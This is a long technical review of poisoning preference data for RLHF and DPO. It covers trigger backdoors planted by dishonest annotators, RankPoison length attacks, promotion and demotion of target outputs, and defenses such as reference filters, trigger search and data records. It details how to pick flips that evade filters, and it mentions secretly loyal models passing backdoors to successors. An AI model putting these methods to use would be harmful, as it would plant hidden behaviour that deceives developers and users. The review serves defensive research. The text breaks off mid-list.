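The attack targets a process like the one Anthropic used for its 2022 preference dataset. Annotators write prompts meant to provoke a harmful answer, read two answers from a model without safety training, and mark the less harmful one as chosen. The attacker is one of these annotators, who ends each of their prompts with a secret trigger and marks the more harmful answer as chosen. The attacker cannot write the answers and does not control the reinforcement learning that follows. The attacker wants the finished model to comply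 with any harmful request containing the trigger and behave safely otherwise.

Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dataset, about 42,500 pairs, because collecting new human comparisons would have cost too much. They added the trigger to a random share of the prompts and flipped the labels of those pairs. They then trained reward models from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2 and tested each on about 2,200 held-out pairs, first as written and then with the trigger added to every prompt. The table shows how often the smaller reward model agreed with the original human label.

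| Poisoning rate | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

At the lowest poisoning rate, 212 poisoned pairs were enough to make the reward model prefer the more harmful answer in most triggered cases. The 13-billion-parameter model did little better, at 45.1%. The effect levels off above a 5% poisoning rate because nearly all the model's usual verdicts are already reversed. A model that reversed all of them would score 26.7%.

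The choice of which pairs to poison mattered little. When Rando and Tramèr chose the pairs with the largest difference in harmfulness according to a clean reward model, the attack was somewhat weaker than with random choice at a 0.5% poisoning rate (49.1%) and stronger at 3% (29.0%). By contrast, Shi and colleagues, whose attack had no trigger, found that carefully chosen flips did far more damage than random ones. A trigger probably makes the choice less important because it gives the reward model a simple rule that it can learn from almost any pair. Six other triggers, one of them a single token long, worked about as well as the first.

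### From the reward model to the language model

A corrupted reward model harms users only if the language model learns from it. Rando and Tramèr trained language models with PPO against the poisoned reward models and had them answer 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. They removed the trigger from the prompts before a clean reward model scored the answers, so the trigger could affect the scores only through the answers.

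For both model sizes, the backdoor appeared in the language model at a poisoning rate of 5% and grew stronger at 10%. The 5% rate is about 2,100 pairs, ten times as many as it took to corrupt the reward model. Answers to ordinary prompts stayed as harmless as before.

PPO is harder to poison because the language model learns from its own answers. A model that has already learned to refuse seldom writes a harmful answer, so the poisoned reward model seldom has one to reward. Poisoning more prompts creates more chances to reward a harmful answer. A 3% poisoning rate was enough when PPO made a second pass over the data or when the poison was limited to prompts about murder, although the murder backdoor hardly spread to other topics. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF tolerates some poison for the same reason that it tolerates honest disagreement between annotators.

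The attack depends on the developer reusing the annotators' prompts for PPO. If the PPO prompts come from somewhere else, the trigger never appears during PPO, so the language model has no chance to learn what the trigger does. DPO has no such second step, and attacks on it succeed less often.

### Poisoning more than one stage

For simplicity, Rando and Tramèr also put the poisoned examples into the supervised fine-tuning stage, but they report that the attack works when that stage is clean too. Newer experiments by Sanderson and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning matters a good deal. They poisoned supervised fine-tuning, preference training or both, using Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters). The trigger was an ordinary English sentence at the end of the prompt.

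Of the 24,500 fine-tuning examples, 4,500 were refusals. Replacing 90 of these refusals (2%) with harmful answers to triggered prompts gave an attack success rate above 90% immediately after fine-tuning. Clean DPO or PPO then brought the rate close to zero. A developer who tested the model at that point would conclude that preference training had removed the backdoor.

It had only gone dormant, as the combined attacks showed. The following results are for Qwen3-1.7B with DPO.

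| Refusals poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The split of 0.5% and 1% uses fewer poisoned examples than 1.5% in DPO alone, although Sanderson and colleagues describe the two as the same total budget. If DPO used all of the roughly 42,500 harmlessness pairs, the split works out to about 450 poisoned examples and the DPO-only attack to about 640.

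With PPO, neither half of the attack worked alone. Flipping 5% of the reward model's training pairs had almost no effect when fine-tuning was clean, but it revived the backdoor in the larger models when 2% of the refusals were also poisoned. Qwen3-1.7B resisted even the combined attack. The failure of reward-model poisoning alone is hard to reconcile with Rando and Tramèr's remark that clean fine-tuning does not stop their attack. However, the two studies used different models and triggers, and Rando and Tramèr compared average reward scores, while Sanderson and colleagues counted harmful answers by hand. The 5% threshold is therefore best treated as a result for LLaMA-2 with both stages poisoned.

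Some developers follow fine-tuning with DPO and then PPO. When Llama 3 was trained this way, a clean DPO stage suppressed a backdoor planted during fine-tuning enough that PPO with a poisoned reward model did not restore it. A backdoor planted during DPO persisted into PPO.

Sanderson and colleagues also tested two attackers who did not know about each other and used different triggers. In the DPO version, a clean reward model gave Llama 3's answers an average score of 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the fine-tuning attacker's trigger and −5.23 with the DPO attacker's trigger. With PPO, neither trigger had much effect. Since the unrelated attackers gave each other little help, the main danger is a single attacker, or a coordinated group, who can plant the same trigger in two training stages.

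### Why ordinary checks miss the trigger

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out pairs, and the poisoned models passed. On ordinary pairs, the smaller ones all scored slightly higher than their clean counterpart, and the larger ones stayed within two percentage points of theirs. None of those prompts contained the trigger, so the test could not reveal it. Tests of a finished language model have the same limitation, and a tester would have to guess the trigger to notice the backdoor. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), small models with a working backdoor respond to the trigger almost every time and still answer about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, as they did before poisoning.

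Searching the training data for harmful text does not help either. Anthropic asked its annotators to provoke harmful answers, so honest pairs contain many dangerous requests and harmful replies, which the reward model needs to learn what to score low. A poisoned pair contains the same kinds of text and differs only in the added trigger and the reversed label.

Rando and Tramèr explicitly assumed that the developer did not check the labels, which is the obvious countermeasure, so their results show the attack's effect on an unprotected pipeline. They did not test a filter, but their figures allow an estimate of how well one would have worked.

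### What a reference reward model would remove

The smallest attack flips the labels of 212 randomly chosen pairs out of 42,537. In this example, the defender uses a reference reward model that matches honest labels 73% of the time and is unaffected by the trigger, and deletes every pair whose label differs from the model's preference. The rest of this subsection reports calculations, not experimental results.

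The reference model would have matched 73% of the 212 original labels, so it differs from about 155 of the flipped ones, and the filter deletes those pairs. It also differs from 27% of the 42,325 honest labels, so the filter deletes about 11,400 honest pairs, roughly 74 for each poisoned pair it removes. About 57 poisoned pairs remain among 31,000, a rate of 0.18%.

For a poisoning rate *p* and a reference with accuracy *a*, the rate after filtering is

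$$p' = \frac{p\,(1-a)}{p\,(1-a) + (1-p)\,a}$$

If 5% of the pairs are poisoned at the start, the filter reduces that share to 1.9%. This is below the 3% at which Rando and Tramèr's random attack failed to survive a single pass of PPO. To have 5% left after filtering, the attacker would need to poison about 12.5% of the pairs, or two and a half times as many. The developer would lose a quarter of the honest data to the filter.

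These figures hold only if the reference is as accurate on the suspect pairs as it was on the test set, which requires trusted training data of the same kind. The reference must also ignore the trigger, as the clean reward model did (73.1% without it, 73.3% with it), and the attacker must choose pairs without regard to the reference. The calculation counts every deleted honest pair as a loss, although some of those labels are annotators' mistakes that the developer would want removed.

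The 57 poisoned pairs that passed the filter are probably less dangerous than 57 random flips would be. They passed because the reference also gave a higher score to the answer that the attacker marked as chosen. In many of them, the original annotator may have been wrong, or the two answers may have been about equally bad. Such pairs do little to teach a new reward model that the trigger reverses the ranking. Rando and Tramèr tested no poisoning rate below 0.5%, so their results don't show whether 57 random flips would work, let alone 57 weak ones.

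An attacker who knew the reference could flip only pairs that it gets wrong, of which there are about 11,500, and the filter would then catch none of the 212 flips. However, the answers marked as chosen would often be the milder ones, which would work against the attacker. Flips of pairs with the most obvious difference in harmfulness would be the easiest to catch, and a similar reference would detect nearly all of them.

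Filtering works much worse if the reference model was trained on data with the same trigger. The next table applies the accuracy figures of Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward models to the same 212 flips.

| Poison in the reference's own training data | Poisoned pairs deleted | Honest pairs deleted | Poisoned pairs left | Rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 155 | 11,400 | 57 | 0.18% |
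| 0.5% | 90 | 10,800 | 122 | 0.39% |
| 5% | 60 | 10,800 | 152 | 0.48% |

In the last row, the filter deletes 28% of the poisoned pairs and 26% of the honest ones, which is barely better than deleting pairs at random. The defender would have no warning, because the poisoned reference scores 74.4% on an ordinary test. A defender who trained the reference on the suspect pairs would probably do slightly worse, since a model tends to agree more with labels it was trained on.

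Judging each pair separately also ignores the best clue, that the poisoned prompts share a word. A defender could group the pairs by the rare words in their prompts and count the disagreements in each group. Among 212 honestly labeled pairs, a clean reference would disagree with about 57 labels, with a standard deviation of 6 or 7. Among the 212 poisoned pairs it would disagree with 155, about 15 standard deviations more. No honestly labeled group would reach that number by chance, even if the defender checked every word in the dataset. The method needs a clean reference and a fixed trigger, and an attacker can vary the trigger's wording.

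### Searching the finished model for its trigger

If poison gets past the filter, a defender can still look for the trigger in the trained model. A 2024 competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, tested how well this works. The organisers trained five copies of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with RLHF, each with its own trigger, and poisoned 25% of the pairs to make sure that every backdoor was strong (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024, *Competition Report*).

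Each team received the five poisoned models and a clean reward model. For each poisoned model, the team had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the answers as harmful as possible when added to any question. Each position could hold any of about 32,000 tokens, so teams could not try every string. The score was the sum of the five models' average rewards on private test questions, so lower was better. It was 12.0 with no triggers and −37.7 with the real ones.

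The organisers received 12 valid entries. The best scored −33.4, which is 91% of the way from the score with no trigger to the score with the real triggers (calculated). The next two scored −29.7 and −20.4, and five entries scored above zero. The runner-up, Kryštof Mitka, found one trigger exactly and another except for its final punctuation mark.

The two best entries both compared the embeddings that the five models store for each token. All five models had started from the same copy of LLaMA-2, and training on a trigger changes the embeddings of its tokens more than usual. The winning team kept the tokens that stood out in every comparison. This left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth, few enough for a random search. Mitka combined similar comparisons with a hint from the organisers that some triggers were readable English, and guessed the missing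 pieces of one phrase.

Defenders can rarely use this method, because they seldom have several models that differ only in their poison. The poisoning rate was also five times what Rando and Tramèr had needed, and the organisers left open whether the methods would work at lower rates. For one model, the winning team found a string that shared no tokens with the real trigger but made the answers more harmful than the trigger did. The string was a jailbreak, an input that defeats the safety training whether or not anyone planted a backdoor.

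Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) again found it difficult to tell jailbreaks from triggers in *ToxScreen*, a much larger test for which they trained about 800 backdoored models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Their defender knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Search methods guided by the model's gradients never found the planted trigger and found general jailbreaks instead. Trying about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger, one after another, put the real trigger first in 14 of 28 cases, though this test was generous because the list of candidates included the answer. In one Llama 3.1 8B model, the median wrong candidate also got past the model's refusals 53% of the time. Hughes and colleagues point out that such a fragile model is suspicious even if nobody finds the trigger.

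Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to extract candidate triggers from the model itself. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. When the Microsoft researchers gave a model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, it often wrote out whole training examples, including the trigger. Their scanner collects 510 such outputs, picks out recurring fragments, and tests which ones change the model's internal activity as a trigger would. It does not need the exact string, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

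Those backdoors came from supervised fine-tuning. If the trigger appeared only in PPO prompts, the model may have less memorised text to leak, because PPO does not train it to reproduce existing text. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor they built. Their method trains a clean model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then searches for prompts on which the two still differ. When they applied it to two models from the 2024 competition, the largest differences were on harmful requests, from which an auditor could tell that something was odd about the models' refusals. The method could not find the triggers themselves, because an arbitrary string has no related prompts that might reveal it. Some of the difference may also be unrelated to the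 backdoors, because any two models with separate safety training refuse in somewhat different ways.

### Keeping records and combining the checks

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a note that the research organisation itself calls rough, argues that it makes sense to keep the data in which a trigger first appeared, because searching blindly for the trigger is so hard. The note focuses mainly on the risk of a future model with a secret loyalty to some person or group, perhaps activated by a password, that helps to build its successors and passes the loyalty on to them.

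The note compares three levels of protection. In Plan C, the company only audits the trained model. Plan B adds security measures that prevent anyone from swapping the audited model for another. Plan A also adds a tamper-proof record of all training data, so an attacker cannot slip in unlogged examples, and the company can filter the data before training and consult it again during the audit. In January 2026, Forethought suspected that the leading companies were still at Plan C. It expects Plan B to be inadequate in the long run, because the attacker can choose any password and the auditor has to find it.

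A tamper-proof record would not stop a dishonest annotator, whose pairs enter it legitimately, but it would strengthen the other checks. An auditor could use the record to list strings that recur in the training prompts, then try each one on the finished model. The long list in the *ToxScreen* test worked only because it included the real trigger, and a list drawn from the record would include it too.

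If the record also shows who labelled each pair, the developer can look for suspicious annotators, even when the trigger varies. Suppose the attacker labels 2,120 pairs and poisons one in ten. A clean reference with 73% accuracy would disagree with about 670 of these labels, compared with 572 for a typical honest annotator. The calculated gap is almost five standard deviations. Honest annotators differ in their standards and the topics they choose, so a gap this large would justify a closer look at the person's pairs but would not prove an attack.

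Forethought also suggests keeping the details of the filter secret within the company. An insider who can repeatedly test poison against the filter may eventually find some that passes, as with flips chosen to suit the reference. Even a defender who fully understands the attack may be unable to filter out the poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe poison in supervised fine-tuning data that survived all 11 data-level defenses they tried. They too recommend combining records of where data came from with audits of the dataset and the trained model.

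For companies without a full record, Forethought proposes an experiment with decoys. The defender plants several passwords in the model, trains it to ignore them, and hopes that it will also stop responding to the attacker's. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested something close to this on six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models carried up to eight backdoors, planted during pretraining or continued pretraining, and the researchers removed one at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, training the model to ignore a trigger that switched its output to German also disabled one that switched it to French. Two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence still worked almost every time after the researchers removed a backdoor of any other kind.

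## Flipped labels aimed at a reward model

An attacker who can flip labels but cannot add a trigger to the prompts only has to decide which pairs to flip. Shi and colleagues found that this choice can matter more than the number of flips. Two overlapping teams had earlier chosen flips for narrower purposes and then tested filters on the poisoned data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, tried to make a language model write longer answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, tried to make a reward model overrate or underrate one particular output.

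### Choosing flips that make answers longer

Commercial services charge by the token, so a wordier model costs its users more. Length also has little to do with safety, so an attacker may be able to change it without making the model fail safety tests. The attack, called RankPoison, uses PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of about 330,000 preference pairs, but only its harmlessness labels. It has three steps for choosing which pairs to flip.

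It first keeps the pairs in which the rejected answer is longer than the chosen one, because flipping any of these rewards length. The second step protects safety. A clean reward model scores both answers, and the attacker computes how much a flip would change the pair's loss. For a pair with margin *d*, the change is

$$\left|-\log\sigma(d) + \log\sigma(-d)\right| = |d|$$

which is just the size of the margin. In the earlier example, a flip raised the loss from 0.20 to 1.70, and the difference is the margin of 1.5. RankPoison keeps the quarter of the dataset with the smallest margins, where the clean model gives both answers nearly the same score. From what remains it flips the pairs with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset, or about 16,500 pairs.

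Wang, Wu and colleagues trained reward models on the clean and poisoned data, then used each reward model to train a language model with PPO. All the models started from LLaMA-7B, an open model from early 2023. For comparison, they also flipped the labels on 5%, chosen at random among the pairs with a longer rejected answer. A separate moderation model, BeaverDam-7B, classified the finished language models' answers as harmful or harmless.

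| Training data | Average answer length in tokens | Answers longer than the clean model's | Reward model's safety accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.10 | not applicable | 69.92% | 7.41% |
| Random flips | 73.51 | 57.09% | 69.86% | 13.65% |
| RankPoison | 85.63 | 73.10% | 68.95% | 9.90% |
| RankPoison, then a loss filter | 76.83 | 65.31% | 69.93% | 11.96% |

RankPoison made the average answer 36% longer (calculated) and harmed safety less than the random flips did. The extra length was often padding. In one example, the poisoned model refused a dangerous request in 127 tokens instead of 46, mostly by repeating its warnings. GPT-4 rated the poisoned model's answers as helpful as the clean model's on 71% of questions and more helpful on 18%, so a helpfulness test would not have revealed the attack either.

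The second step accounts for much of this. Without it, answers grew to 116 tokens on average, but 16.67% of them were harmful. The attacker does not need a clean reward model for this step, because BeaverDam-7B worked about as well (75.72% of answers longer, 8.31% harmful). The 8.31% may be too low, since BeaverDam-7B both chose the flips and judged the results.

RankPoison failed at a poisoning rate of 1% and needed at least 3%. Above 5% it became weaker, because the attacker ran out of pairs with both a small margin and a large difference in length. The attack also worked on LLaMA-13B and on the harmlessness part of Anthropic's collection, but it barely worked on OPT-6.7B, another open model. OPT-6.7B was a poor test because its clean version already gave harmful answers 41% of the time. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters. *POISONBENCH*, a later benchmark of 22 models by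 Fu, Sharma and colleagues, found that larger models are not always more resistant to poisoned preferences.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also built a backdoor version that lengthens answers only when a question opens with a certain common word. Many prompts already contain the word, so the attacker doesn't need to insert it, and a search for rare words would not find it. The poisoned model's answer was longer than the clean model's for 70.15% of questions with the trigger and 54.37% of those without. The attack also lowered the reward model's safety accuracy on questions with the trigger, to 60.15% compared with 70.97% for the clean model. The two were about equal on all other questions, so a developer would have to test the questions with the trigger separately to notice the drop.

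### Removing the pairs with the highest loss

To test filtering, Wang, Wu and colleagues discarded the 5% of pairs with the highest training loss and retrained on the rest. This removed about 39% of the length added to the model's answers (calculated), but the share of harmful answers rose from 9.90% to 11.96%.

A likely reason is that many of the discarded pairs were unflipped. The clean reward model ranked only 69.92% of the test pairs correctly. On the other 30% its margin was negative, which means a loss above 0.69. If the training data was at all similar, far more than 5% of it was unflipped pairs with a high loss, and the filter removed only 5%.

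RankPoison's flips, by contrast, have a modest loss. If the clean model gives a pair a margin of 0.3, flipping the label raises the loss from 0.55 to 0.85. An unpoisoned pair with a margin of −1.5 has a loss of 1.70, so the filter removes that pair first. The second step of the attack was meant to preserve safety, but it also keeps the loss of the flipped pairs too low for the filter to catch them.

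Honest safety pairs can have a high loss because both answers are harmful and people disagree about which is worse, or because the annotator made a mistake. The loss can also be high when the label is right but the harm is subtle, as when a polite answer contains dangerous advice and a blunt one does not. A reward model that has learned to favour politeness gets such a pair wrong, and needs it to correct that error. A loss filter cannot distinguish these cases.

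The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Wang, Wu and colleagues did not check which pairs the filter removed, and they did not run it on clean data, which would have shown how much harm the filter does alone. The reward model's safety accuracy rose slightly after filtering, from 68.95% to 69.93%, even as the language model became more harmful. They note the same mismatch elsewhere in their experiments but do not explain it. A developer who judged the filter by the reward model's accuracy would have concluded that it helped.

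### Raising or lowering the score of one output

Wu and colleagues studied attacks with a more precise goal, changing how one target output scores relative to others. A promotion attack aims to raise the target's score above those of other outputs, and a demotion attack aims to push it below them. A seller might promote a product or demote a competitor's. The success rate of a promotion is the share of other outputs that score below the target under the poisoned reward model. To make the task hard, they promoted the output with the lowest score under a clean model and demoted the one with the highest.

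They developed two kinds of attack. The gradient-based attack treats each label as a number that can change gradually, and estimates how a small change in each one would affect the target's lead over the average output:

$$U = R_\theta(c) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_\theta(x_i)$$

Here *c* is the target, the *x*ᵢ are other outputs, and θ stands for the reward model's parameters. The labels affect *U* only through training, so the attacker needs to know how the trained parameters would shift if a label changed by a small amount δ. For a model trained until its loss 𝓛 stops falling, calculus gives the answer without retraining:

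$$\frac{d\theta}{d\delta} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{d\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}}{d\delta}$$

The matrix *H* holds the second derivatives of the loss. The attacker repeats the estimate from several random starting points, averages the results, and flips the labels with the largest estimated effect.

The matrix *H* has a row and a column for every parameter, so it is far too large to compute for a language model. A standard shortcut that avoids building the matrix still took about 12 hours per attack on video games and about 5 hours on product reviews. Compressing the inputs beforehand worked better.

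The second method, rank-by-distance, needs no calculus. To promote a target, the attacker flips the pairs whose rejected output is most similar to it. To demote a target, the attacker flips the pairs whose chosen output is most similar. The attacker can measure similarity by comparing the raw inputs, their embeddings or their reward scores. With raw inputs, the attack requires no knowledge of the reward model, and a person could do something like it by hand.

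### Success rates in four domains

The language-model test used 30,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and a reward model trained from LLaMA-7B. Two control tests, one with three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo and the other with three Atari games, used pairs of short recordings instead of pairs of answers. The last test used Amazon customer reviews of home and kitchen products as outputs, paired according to their ratings.

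The language model was by far the most vulnerable. Rank-by-distance attacks reached 100% success for both promotion and demotion with 0.3% of the labels flipped, or about 90 labels. This test was run only once because it needed so much computation, while the other domains had five runs each. With Amazon comments, flipping 5% of the labels gave 100% success, and flipping 1% gave 60–70%. With 10% flipped, promotion succeeded about 90% of the time for one simulated robot, Hopper, and just over half the time for the other two, Reacher and Walker2D. In the Atari games, promotion succeeded almost 50% of the time with 5% flipped.

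The gradient-based attack was stronger at promoting outputs for the simulated robots, but rank-by-distance was stronger on Amazon comments when the reward model was a neural network. In the first version of the paper, Wu and colleagues also reported that the robots' reward models were quite robust to random label flips.

A high score matters most if a language model learns from it, so Wu and colleagues ran RLHF with poisoned reward models, this time with a randomly chosen target response. The trained model gave that response less than 1% of the time without an attack, 93% of the time with 1% of the labels flipped, and 99% of the time with 5% flipped. RankPoison needed at least 3% to affect response length, and Rando and Tramèr needed 5% for a backdoor that worked on any request. The experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but it makes sense that changing one response takes fewer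 labels than changing a general behavior.

### Four defenses

Wu and colleagues tried four existing defenses, all originally built for other kinds of training data:

- **Spectral outliers.** This embedding filter joins the embeddings of the two outputs, always with the chosen one first, and removes the pairs that stand out along the main direction of variation. Because the order depends on the label, the filter can in principle react to a flip.
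- **Meta-Sift.** This method trains and evaluates models repeatedly to find a part of the data that is free of poison.
- **Loss outliers.** This loss filter removed 1.5 times as many pairs as the attacker had flipped, a number that a real defender would not know.
- **ALIBI.** This method adds random noise to every label and then uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each original label was. It removes no pairs. Its purpose is to limit how much any single label can influence the model.

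The table gives the results by domain.

| Domain | Spectral outliers | Loss outliers | ALIBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model safety, 0.3% flipped | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Simulated robots | Little effect in most cases | Little effect in most cases | Helped with Hopper and Walker2D, but not Reacher |
| Atari games | Generally ineffective | Limited, usually close to ALIBI | Limited, but the best of the three |
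| Amazon comments | Little effect | Little effect | At 10% flipped, cut success from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion |

The table omits Meta-Sift because Wu and colleagues don't discuss its results separately. They left it out of the language-model test because training so many models would have taken too much compute. Overall, they concluded that no defense worked consistently.

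ALIBI did best of the four defenses, and it is the only one that does not try to identify the poisoned data. But attacks still succeeded 40% or 60% of the time against it, which is too often to consider them under control. In the robot tests, attacks that flipped 10% of the labels were still fairly successful against every defense.

The loss filter's failure outside the language-model test needs a different explanation from the one for RankPoison. The simulated robots' labels came from the simulator's own reward, so no careless or divided annotators produced honest pairs with a high loss. Memorisation is a more likely cause. The robots' reward models made 2,000 passes over 1,250 pairs, and the neural network for Amazon comments fitted 100% of its training labels. A model that can fit every label can also fit the flipped ones, and their loss then falls along with the rest. By contrast, the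 ten reward models in the earlier study of annotator errors made a single pass, and about a quarter of the training labels still contradicted their scores. A loss filter would probably work better if the defender measured the loss early in training.

### Why 90 flips were enough

Wu and colleagues attribute the weakness of the language-model test to the structure of the dataset. The dataset consists of comparisons between a fairly small set of responses to a fairly small set of prompts, so many outputs recur in identical or nearly identical form. A target therefore has many near-duplicates in the data, and flipping the labels on pairs that contain them changes its score a lot.

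If a harmful answer and its near-copies appear in 90 pairs and lose every time, an attacker can make them win every time by flipping all 90 labels. This poisons 0.3% of the dataset but 100% of the pairs that determine the harmful answer's score, so no correct labels remain to offset the flips. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack that uses the same concentration, flipping labels only on pairs about a chosen topic.

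Wu and colleagues give this as the reason the attack worked, but it may also explain why the defenses failed. A loss filter depends on the rest of the data to contradict a wrong label, and here the nearest data agrees with it. The spectral filter searches for a direction that explains much of the variation in the whole dataset, and 90 pairs in 30,000 may be too few to create one. The kind of noise ALIBI adds can hide one person's label, but it averages out over many labels that agree. In a simplified example, if the noise reversed one label in five, about 72 of the 90 would still favour the target.

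By the same reasoning, a defender could remove near-duplicate outputs before training, or limit how many pairs each group of similar outputs may contribute, so that the attacker would have fewer useful labels to flip. Neither study tested this. Some repetition is also useful because it lets honest annotators outvote one another's mistakes.

### Who could make these flips

Both attacks assume that the attacker can choose which pairs to flip from the whole dataset, which few annotators can do. PKU-SafeRLHF had only 70 annotators, and Wu and colleagues point out that four dishonest ones could have poisoned nearly 6% of the dataset. A single annotator with an equal share of the work labels about 1.4% of the pairs, almost five times as many as the 0.3% attack flipped. But if the pairs were handed out at random, that annotator would see only one or two of the 90 pairs the attack targets.

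The full attack therefore suits someone who can edit the finished dataset, or an annotator who receives many pairs on the same subject. When Wu and colleagues limited the attacker to part of the data, the attack's success fell fairly slowly, but they tested this only on the robots and Atari games. Wang, Wu and colleagues likewise list the need for access to the entire dataset as a limitation of RankPoison.

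To make such attacks harder, Wu and colleagues recommend hiring many annotators, giving each a small share of the data, and settling each label by majority vote. If 4 of 70 annotators are dishonest and three random annotators judge each pair, dishonest annotators hold the majority on about 0.7% of pairs (calculated), compared with 5.7% when one person judges each pair. The protection is weaker on close calls, because a dishonest annotator decides the label whenever the two honest ones disagree, and RankPoison preferentially selects pairs whose two answers look about equally safe. Three judgments also cost three times as much as one.

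### What a trusted reference might catch

None of these defenses used a reward model trained on separate, trusted data. The loss filters took their scores from models trained on the suspect pairs, so the poison could influence those scores. The tests therefore do not show how well a consistency filter would work with a reference model trained on clean data.

These results also do not show what an adaptive attack would achieve, because in both cases the flips that got past the filters had not been optimised to do so. Wu and colleagues did not design their attacks to be stealthy, and only checked afterwards that the poisoned reward models' test accuracy had not fallen much. RankPoison is designed to evade safety tests of the trained model, but not a filter on the data.

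A clean reference would probably do well against the promotion attack on the worst output. The attacker flips pairs whose rejected outputs resemble the lowest-scoring one in the dataset. A reference with similar preferences would also score those outputs very low, so most of the flipped pairs would have strongly negative margins. The defender could discard only the pairs with the most negative margins and lose few honest ones. An attack promoting an output of middling quality would be harder to filter, because the flips would produce less extreme margins.

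RankPoison is harder to filter because it selects pairs with small margins under a clean reward model. A similar reference model would give the flipped pairs margins close to zero, some of them positive. A filter that removed only pairs with strongly negative margins would miss nearly all the poison.

A cut-off at zero would do somewhat better. A reference that agrees with 70% of honest labels, about the accuracy of the clean model above, would discard 30% of the honest pairs. If it also caught 70% of the flips, as it would with randomly chosen ones, it would reduce a 5% poisoning rate to 2.2%, below the 3% that RankPoison needs. If it caught only half, as seems plausible for pairs with such small margins, the rate would be 3.6%.

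The flips that pass the filter would also remain effective, unlike flips meant to make a model harmful. RankPoison is designed to make a model's answers longer, and a flipped pair rewards the longer answer regardless of which answer is safer.

An attacker who expected this filter would need to change only the second step. Instead of pairs with small margins, they would keep pairs where the reference scores the rejected answer higher, so that every flip passed a cut-off at zero. Such pairs should be plentiful, since the clean model disagreed with about 30% of the labels and the attack needs 5%. Many of these flips would correct an annotator's mistake, so safety scores might not fall at all. Nobody has tested this version. A defender would find little evidence in any single pair, but across the whole dataset the longer answer would win more often than before.

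Wang, Wu and colleagues say RankPoison is not stronger partly because it reaches the language model only through the reward model. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) studies label flips against DPO instead. Theoretical work has begun to estimate the fewest flips an attacker needs. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) does this for reward models, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) does it for a simplified form of DPO.

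## Flipped labels aimed at direct preference optimization

DPO has no separate reward model, so a flipped label affects the language model directly. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, tested whether an attacker can exploit this by choosing which labels to flip, and whether filters can find those flips. The experiments date from 2024. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, a longer version of the paper, gives fuller results for two of the three models.

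They used the same 42,537 harmlessness pairs as Rando and Tramèr and built the same kind of backdoor. In a second attack, they flipped labels without changing the prompts. In both attacks, the attacker can choose which pairs to poison from the whole dataset and can first train a model on the clean version.

### Choosing pairs by their DPO score

For a pair with implicit margin *d*, the gradient of the DPO loss is

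$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-d)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the direction that makes the chosen output more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor σ(−*d*) sets how strongly the pair moves the model in that direction. Computing the bracketed term for every pair takes a lot of computation, while the margin needs only the probabilities of the two outputs. Pathmanathan and colleagues therefore rank pairs by the margin alone, which they call the DPO score. The attacker trains a model on the clean data, scores every pair with it, and flips the pairs with the highest scores.

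Flipping a high-margin pair gives it a large weight, although it had almost none before the flip. At a margin of 3, the original weight is σ(−3), or about 0.05. The flip reverses the margin's sign, which raises the weight to σ(3), or about 0.95. The pairs that the clean model has learned best are therefore the ones it gets most wrong once the attacker flips them.

The weight cannot be the whole explanation, though. Flipping that pair removes a pull of 0.05 in the correct direction and adds a pull of 0.95 in the wrong one, a total change of 1. Flipping a pair with a margin of 0.1 removes 0.475 and adds 0.525, also a total change of 1. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* proves that in a simplified form of DPO, flipping a pair always shifts its gradient by the same amount, whatever the model has learned so far. The size of the shift depends on how the two outputs differ.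 Flipping a pair of equally bad answers teaches the model little. High-scoring pairs probably do more damage because one of their answers is clearly more harmful, so each flip teaches the model to prefer the more harmful answer.

Pathmanathan and colleagues compared the score with three other ways of choosing pairs:

- **Random choice.**
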